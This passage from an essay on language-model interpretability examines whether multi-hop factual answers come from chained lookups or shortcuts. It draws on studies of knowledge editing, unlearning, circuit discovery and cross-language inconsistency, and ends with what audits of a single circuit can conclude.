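| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The jump from 3.9% to 39.8% could be strong evidence for the unedited copy, because a shortcut doesn't pass through the edited fact and we wouldn't expect extra copies of the edit to help against one. But a crude edit could also explain the jump. When the second fact is edited, the right answer is the word that the edit trains the model to produce, and a crude enough edit could produce it whatever the question. The six-layer edit was crude, scoring 17% on a separate test of whether similar subjects keep their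 original answers, compared with 76% for layer 5 alone. When the first fact is edited, the right answer is a different word, and the extra copies didn't help.

Some of the failures also come from changes in wording. GPT-J gave the new answer to a reworded single-fact question 92.5% of the time after the first fact was edited at layer 5, but only 31.7% of the time after the same edit at layer 20. Much of the decline in the table's middle column may therefore not come from a failure to chain facts.

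### Supplying the new bridge entity

A cleaner test is to teach the model a new intermediate fact and see whether the old answer goes away. Shi (2026) did this in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, using 213 MQuAKE questions in which only an earlier fact had changed, so the correct answer was never the word the edit had taught. After fine-tuning on the new fact, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled it at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. For example, after an edit changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, Qwen2.5 7B still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

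Shi examined the model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country where gelato originated". He compared it with the states the original model forms when it reads the names of the old and new entities in a neutral sentence. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. In most questions, then, later layers still received a state closer to the old entity, which is Italy in the gelato example.

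He then replaced that state with the one for the new entity. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the editing method. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the second step often works when it has the right input. This is the most direct evidence that many old answers come from an unedited copy.

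This doesn't rule out a contribution from shortcuts. When the phrase ends in the head entity's name, as in "the country of origin of gelato", replacing the state at that position could also remove information that a shortcut from gelato to Rome would need. We could measure the shortcut by inserting an unrelated country and counting how often the model still answers "Rome", then checking whether models keep the original answer more often for pairs with high co-occurrence counts.

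Many of the errors fit neither explanation. In 25% to 56% of them, the model named the new bridge entity itself. For example, when the changed fact made a skater a citizen of Latvia, the model gave "Latvia" as her country's official language. Llama 2 made the same kind of mistake when it named Mozart's mother instead of her husband.

Shi's own editing method adds a penalty during fine-tuning for the distance between the model's state $h$ at the end of the phrase and the original model's state $e$ for the new entity:

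$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}.$$

Another term holds the states for other subjects in place. With this method, Qwen2.5 got 71% of the 213 questions right, compared with 54% on the original facts. Under stricter scoring, which rejects any answer that also names the bridge entity or the old answer, the figures were 50% and 35%. The method also raised Llama 3 8B from 17% to 49% on the invented people used by Balesni and colleagues. This fits their suggestion that a model may learn a new fact in a form suited to stating the fact but not to looking up the next one.

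### What this means for editing and unlearning

If the model's multi-step computation uses an unedited copy of the fact, a better editing method can fix many dependent answers at once, as Shi found. If the model instead uses a shortcut that bypasses the edited fact, a developer may have to find and correct each dependent answer separately.

Another option is to keep the edits outside the weights. Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, a system that stores each edit as a sentence, has the model break a question into single-fact questions, and checks each answer against the stored sentences. With GPT-J, MeLLo got 38.9% of the questions right when it handled the edits for one case at a time, close to the 39.5% the unedited model got when it wrote out its steps. MeLLo's accuracy fell to 14.2% when it had to search through the edits from all 3,000 cases.

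Unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove information from a model, has a similar weakness. If the developer removes the link between Dallas and Texas but the model still associates Dallas with Austin, anyone who asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas can work out the state from the answer. Asking the model which state Dallas is in wouldn't reveal this, so a test of unlearning should include questions that depend on the deleted fact. It matters less here whether a right answer comes from a shortcut or from a leftover copy of the fact, because the information is recoverable either way.

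## Whether the mixture explains inconsistent answers

A model can contradict itself even if nobody has edited it. If a mixture of routes is the cause, we should be able to predict from the routes which questions will get conflicting answers. To test this, we need a definition of inconsistency that doesn't assume any particular cause.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Let $A(q)$ be the answer to which a model gives the highest probability after the prompt $q$. A model can then be inconsistent in at least four ways:

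| Kind | What consistency requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | $A(q) = A(q')$ if $q$ and $q'$ mean the same | "Austin" to one wording, "Houston" to another |
| Language | The same answer after translation | "Austin" in English, "Houston" in French |
| Answering and judging | The model accepts the statement that $A(q)$ is the answer | "Austin", then "No" when asked whether Austin is right |
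| Whole and parts | $A(r_2(r_1(x))) = A(r_2(A(r_1(x))))$ | "Houston", although its single answers lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin |

None of these tests depends on whether the answers are right. A model that names Houston as the capital of Texas and also answers "Houston" to the Dallas question is wrong but consistent.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to multiple-choice options across different wordings of the same sentence. The average correlation was below 0.2 in every model except a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it was above 0.7. The paper concludes that the models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated inputs.

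That conclusion may be too strong, because some of the models' probabilities barely changed between wordings. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and after a paraphrase, 24%, 25%, 25% and 26%. The correlation between the two sets is −1, the lowest possible, even though the model gave the options nearly equal probabilities both times. A low correlation can therefore result from a lack of knowledge as well as from conflict.

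*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave inconsistent answers to the same questions in English and Japanese. This is a case study of one assistant, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. If the translated words have slightly different meanings, each answer could be right in its own language.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measures a mismatch similar to the one between answering and judging. It compares a model's rating of a claim as true with its rating of the same claim as false, which should add up to one. With relevant evidence in the prompt, the ratings added up to exactly one for 215 of 288 pairs in a Qwen model and 210 of 288 in a Llama model. In all the models tested, the mismatch was larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A model given the evidence shouldn't need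 to recall much from memory, so factual shortcuts are unlikely to explain the remaining failures.

Shi's fine-tuned models recalled nearly all the edited facts but missed most of the two-hop questions that depended on them, so their answers to whole questions often didn't match their answers to the parts.

### How a change of weight could reverse an answer

The hypothesis is that rewording a question changes how much each route contributes, which can put a different answer first. Suppose a model associates Dallas more strongly with Houston than with Austin, and that its two routes add these invented amounts to the logits:

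| | Austin | Houston | Austin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step route | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If we ignore all other answers, a lead of 0.5 gives Austin a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%, and leaves 38% for Houston. If a new wording halves the contribution of the multi-step route, Austin's total falls to 2.5 and Houston's to 3, so the probabilities swap and the model outputs "Houston".

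With a weight $m$ on the multi-step route and $s$ on the shortcut, Austin's lead is

$$D = 2m - 1.5s.$$

Austin comes first whenever $m$ is more than three quarters of $s$. Halving both weights leaves it ahead by 0.25, with a probability of 56%. Rescaling the whole vector just before the unembedding therefore can't reverse the answer. To do that, the rewording has to affect the routes differently, for instance by changing what an attention head attends to or by making the model identify Texas later.

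If the shortcut favours Austin instead, with 2.5 for Austin and 1 for Houston, the same changes hardly matter. These are Austin's probabilities:

| Weight of the multi-step route | Routes disagree | Routes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 92% |

The hypothesis therefore predicts no reversals when both routes rank the same answer first, and the most reversals when they disagree and are nearly equal in strength. It also predicts that a rewording that changes the answer will change it every time, even without random sampling, because the change comes from the prompt. These predictions assume that nothing else affects the ranking, but attention heads that suppress an answer, like those Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2, could reverse it on their own.

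The prediction about near balance doesn't distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Under almost any explanation, a model changes its answer more easily when the two leading answers have similar scores. A better test would compare two questions on which the model is equally confident. Suppose the multi-step route adds 2 to Austin's lead on the first question and the shortcut subtracts 1.5, while on the second question they add 0.3 and 0.2. Austin leads by 0.5 on both questions, but halving the multi-step route's contribution changes the lead to −0.5 on the first and only to 0.35 on the second. If routes explain contradictions, the model should change its answer much more easily on the first question.

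The final answer can also be one that neither route ranks first. Suppose San Antonio gets 2.5 from the multi-step route and 2.2 from the shortcut. Its total of 4.7 is higher than Austin's 4 and Houston's 3.5, so we can't always infer from a wrong answer which route was stronger.

### Naming a colour and checking a colour

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how a model's answer to a question could conflict with its judgment of whether that answer is true. According to *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, The Decoder's report on an MIT Technology Review feature, Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

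The published experiment supports part of this. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain why an attention head attends where it does, which the earlier graphs could not show. The score that determines a head's attention from one position to another depends on the vectors at both positions, $x_q$ and $x_k$. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

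$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \dots$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix, and the dots stand for constant terms and errors. The sum shows, for example, how much the combination of "yellow" and "banana" affects the head's attention.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, then repeated the question with red. They found two sets of attention heads that directly check whether the colour fits the banana. The concordance heads attend more strongly to "banana" when the colour is yellow, which leads to features for plausible properties and then to "Yes". The discordance heads attend more strongly to "banana" when the colour is red, which leads to features for discordant statements and then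 to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In the yellow prompt, turning down a "yellow" feature and turning up a "red" one at the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No", possibly because several aspects of a statement have to match before the model answers "Yes".

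The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the researchers again saw no clear sign that it first computed the sum. Instead, features for numbers separated by 5 interacted with the "5" in the prompt. This is a valid way to check the equation, since two numbers that differ by 5 satisfy it. But a model that works this way could check a sum correctly and still make a mistake when computing it.

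Kamath and colleagues did not trace a prompt that asks Haiku to name the banana's colour, so their experiment can't establish that naming the colour and checking a statement about it are unconnected. Both presumably start from the same features for "banana" and may use some of the same stored information. Haiku also judged these statements correctly, so the experiment provides a possible mechanism for contradictions but doesn't include an example of one.

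### Circuits that change with the prompt

If a model's reliance on each route changes with the wording of a question, the circuits behind its answers should change too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four simple tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote several variants of each task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and a variant adds a third person.

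For each variant, they kept the 5% of connections that contributed most to the right answer. They tested this circuit by disabling everything else and measuring its faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's lead over an alternative, in the circuit $C$, the whole model $G$, and the model with the circuit disabled, $\varnothing$. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full lead. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. A circuit transfers if it does about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit:

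| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding an item in a list | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The drop could be large. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for finding the first item in a list scored 0.93 on questions about the first item and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models mix several ways of locating an item, in proportions that depend on the item's place in the list.

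But only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Most of the pairs not among the 43 transferred in one direction, which could happen when one circuit contains the other. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. The total of 43 out of 136 also mostly reflects the list task, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the pairs.

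The tasks also have little to do with contradictions. None of them requires a model to recall an intermediate fact, and Rai and colleagues used only tasks that the models performed reasonably well. A model can therefore use partly different circuits for two prompts and answer both correctly, just as two routes in the Dallas example can lead to the same answer.

### Different circuits with the same function

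Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models repeated sequences to continue. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the answer is "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from prompts that differed only in how common their tokens were in the models' training data.

Connections found for tokens of one frequency also worked for tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits for rare tokens contained more connections, but repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues call the apparent specialised mechanism for rare tokens "phantom specialization".

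To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pair after another. Disabling components confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests also detected the difference. This makes the negative result on rare and common tokens more convincing. However, the tests didn't examine individual features or token positions, so they might miss a change between two routes that end in the same MLP, as might a split of the logit by component.

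These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompt and found that some circuits failed on other variants. Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared. In Rai and colleagues' repeated-sequence task, the closest to Makou and colleagues' main task, the circuits also transferred in every case.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task can have many valid mechanisms in the same model. They searched GPT-2 for a small network that could complete the Mary and John sentences by itself, then searched for another while penalising connections they had already used. Both networks chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96.

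I think this goes beyond the evidence if it means that each network works independently when the model runs normally. When the researchers removed the first network from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though about 93% of the second network's connections were still in place. Either some of the 96 connections the two networks share are essential, or the rest of the model prevents the second network from working. A search for connections that perform a task in isolation may assemble a network that the intact model doesn't use in that form.

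Together, these studies show that comparing the circuit diagrams for two prompts isn't enough to tell whether the model took different routes. We also have to test whether each circuit works on the other prompt and whether disabling it changes the full model's answer.

### The same question in two languages

Comparing languages is a good way to look for competing routes because the same fact can be common in one language and rare in another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied models that answer a multi-hop question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. They attribute the wrong answers to the model failing to retrieve facts it contains.

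Tracing the computation showed that the same neurons store the facts regardless of language. The model also uses the same important attention heads in each language, but in languages with less training text, these heads fail to pass information along the reasoning chain to the right neurons. Fine-tuning only these heads significantly improved multi-hop answers, and the improvement carried over to other languages.

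Anthropic reports related evidence that Claude shares internal concepts across languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active.

The fine-tuning result is decent evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main cause. If the model lacked the facts, changing how a few attention heads route information shouldn't restore many of the answers. The heads may have learned some of the answers themselves, but that is a less likely explanation for improvements in languages not used in training.

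This weakness is in the multi-step route and needn't involve a shortcut. In the invented example, poor attention in one language would reduce $m$. The answer could then change if the shortcut favoured Houston, but even without a shortcut the model might fail because the second lookup never received the right input.

A shortcut could also widen the gap between languages by improving the English answers. English documents mention Dallas and Austin together far more often than documents in most other languages do, so a direct association could help an English prompt more. The multi-step route would then seem to work better in English than it does. To separate these effects, researchers could compare questions whose head entity and answer often appear together in English with questions where they rarely do. If shortcuts contribute, the gap between languages should be larger for the frequent pairs,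 even when the model knows all the single facts in both languages.

### Other causes of contradictory answers

The most ordinary cause is sampling. Chat systems often pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so they can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. In the invented example, Austin has a probability of 62% and Houston 38%. Two samples from the same prompt would disagree with a probability of

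$$2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 0.47.$$

If we instead take one sample from each of the two wordings, whose probabilities are reversed, the answers disagree about 53% of the time. Reversing the preferred answer therefore raises the rate of disagreement by only six percentage points. A study that compares one sampled answer per wording could easily miss the effect or mistake ordinary randomness for it. Comparing the probabilities, or always taking the most likely word, avoids this problem.

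Turning off sampling doesn't remove all variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives a slightly different result from $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it handles at once. This usually changes the model's choice of word only if two words are nearly tied for most likely, but in a long answer one changed word can affect everything after it.

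A model may also answer inconsistently because it lacks one of the facts it needs. If it hasn't learned which state a small town is in, its answer may depend on minor details of the wording. Another possible cause is training text that contains conflicting claims. Nigeria's capital was Lagos until 1991 and has been Abuja since, so a model may learn both and give the older answer to a question phrased like an older document. This would be a conflict between two single-step associations, with no intermediate step skipped.

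Finally, the second hop may come too late, as Biran and colleagues proposed, or lose to the bridge entity, as when Llama 2 answered "Maria" instead of "Leopold". Some simple checks can separate most of these causes:

| Cause | Same prompt, no sampling | Answers to single facts | Effect of written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes disagree | Always the same | Right | Should help |
| Sampling | Always the same | Vary only when sampled | May not help |
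| Rounding errors | Can change near a tie | Can change near a tie | May not help |
| Missing fact | Always the same | At least one is wrong | Shouldn't help much |
| Conflicting training text | Always the same | Depend on the wording | May not help |
| Late second hop | Always the same | Right | Should help |

The checks can't distinguish disagreeing routes from a late second hop. Both may also contribute to the same error, because a late second hop weakens the multi-step route and makes it easier for a shortcut to determine the answer. The wrong answer is better evidence of the cause. "Maria" suggests that the model didn't finish the second hop, because she is the bridge entity. In the Dallas example, "Houston" would suggest an association with Dallas, especially if the model still gave that answer after a researcher removed the features for Texas.

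### How close the experiments come to a direct test

Researchers could test the explanation directly by measuring both routes on one wording of a question, then using the measurements to predict whether another wording will change the answer. They would have to make these predictions before seeing the new answers, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions based only on the total lead, a measure of the model's confidence. If measuring the routes doesn't make the predictions more accurate, the mixture adds nothing to the explanation.

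Several studies have done parts of this test. Lindsey and colleagues traced both routes but didn't measure how much each contributed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted weights to mechanisms that aren't shortcuts. Ju and colleagues measured shortcuts only indirectly, by counting documents.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) links internal differences to inconsistency more directly. It compares the circuits a model uses to give the same fact in a short answer and in a long one. The circuits were more similar for facts the model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one. The difference was statistically significant on all six measures of similarity.

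We would expect this if a change of mechanism causes some inconsistent answers. But each fact in the inconsistent group has one right and one wrong answer, so the circuits may differ because they produce different words. The facts that a model gets right twice are also probably better known, which could make their circuits clearer and more repeatable. Makou and colleagues' repeated searches show that some structural differences mean very little. Even a real change of mechanism might not be a switch from a multi-step route to a shortcut.

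Work on balancing parentheses in code gives some support to the idea that competition between mechanisms causes errors. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier study that found several competing mechanisms for this task. According to its title, errors occur when faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. A similar experiment on two-hop questions would be more informative if researchers chose cases where the shortcut and the intermediate fact favour different answers.

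### Whether contradictory answers count against belief

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compares a language model to a book in which pizza is described as the best food on one page and pasta on another. In his view, it would be a mistake to ask what the book really thinks, because it's a book. The Decoder, which quotes his comment from MIT Technology Review, concludes that it might be a fundamental category error to assume that language models are coherent in the way humans are.

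If separate mechanisms in a model produce an answer and judge it, the model can assert something and then reject it without concealing anything. This could explain some apparent dishonesty. It also means that a single answer may not reflect a settled opinion.

The comparison with a book is less convincing when applied to routes. The pages of a book don't affect each other, but two routes add to the same logits and usually produce one answer. A model's earlier answers in a conversation are also part of its input, so one claim can influence the next. People contradict themselves too. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas may still blurt out "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but we wouldn't normally conclude that they have no beliefs about Texas.

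Part of the disagreement is about what belief requires. On one view, a model believes that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas if it reliably gives that answer in different wordings. A strong shortcut could meet this standard. On a stricter view, the belief must also fit with the model's other beliefs and change when they do. A shortcut would not meet that standard, because the model would keep answering "Austin" after learning that Dallas was in Ohio. Haiku's switch to "Sacramento" when researchers replaced Texas with California is better evidence of belief in the stricter sense, at least for that prompt.

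In the Copilot study, the researchers also pointed out the inconsistencies to the assistant and considered three kinds of response. The assistant could deny that the questions were of the same type, correct itself in a way that removed the inconsistency, or make corrections that were themselves inconsistent. A person who believes something would normally give one of the first two responses. But a chatbot's apology is weak evidence that it has revised anything, because the user's complaint is now part of the prompt and may be enough to change the answer.

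Describing what a model does with a particular fact is more informative than saying whether the model believes it. A model may state the fact in most wordings, accept it as true in some, and fail to use it in two-hop questions. If its answers depend this much on the wording, no single prompt can show what it believes.

### What an audit can conclude from one circuit

An auditor who finds and disables a circuit that produces an unwanted answer may not have fixed the problem. The model might still give that answer to a differently worded prompt by using another mechanism.

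A circuit can also pass the usual test while containing more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about items in a list and extracted a single circuit from the mixture in Llama 3.1. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the lists. Circuits extracted separately for each task did badly on the other task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. About 28% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for lists. An auditor who saw only the high scores could easily take the mixed circuit for a single mechanism.

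Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by the connections that contribute to each answer before looking for circuits. Sorting separated the different tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Sorting may therefore reveal a large change of mechanism but miss a moderate shift in weight between two routes, and a moderate shift would be enough to explain the Dallas example.

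Researchers disagree about how much such audits are undermined when a task has several circuits. Chen and colleagues say that a discovered circuit is meaningful and affects the answer, but that auditors shouldn't call it the mechanism for the task. Makou and colleagues' results are more reassuring, since many circuits that looked different performed the same computation. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also found that a common way of testing circuits, which keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

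An audit mainly needs to establish whether the unwanted behaviour survives when the circuit is disabled. An auditor could test this in the full model with new wordings, other languages and questions that depend on the same fact. If the behaviour persists, the model has another route or a copy of the information that the first search missed. Even if the behaviour disappears, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt the auditor tried.
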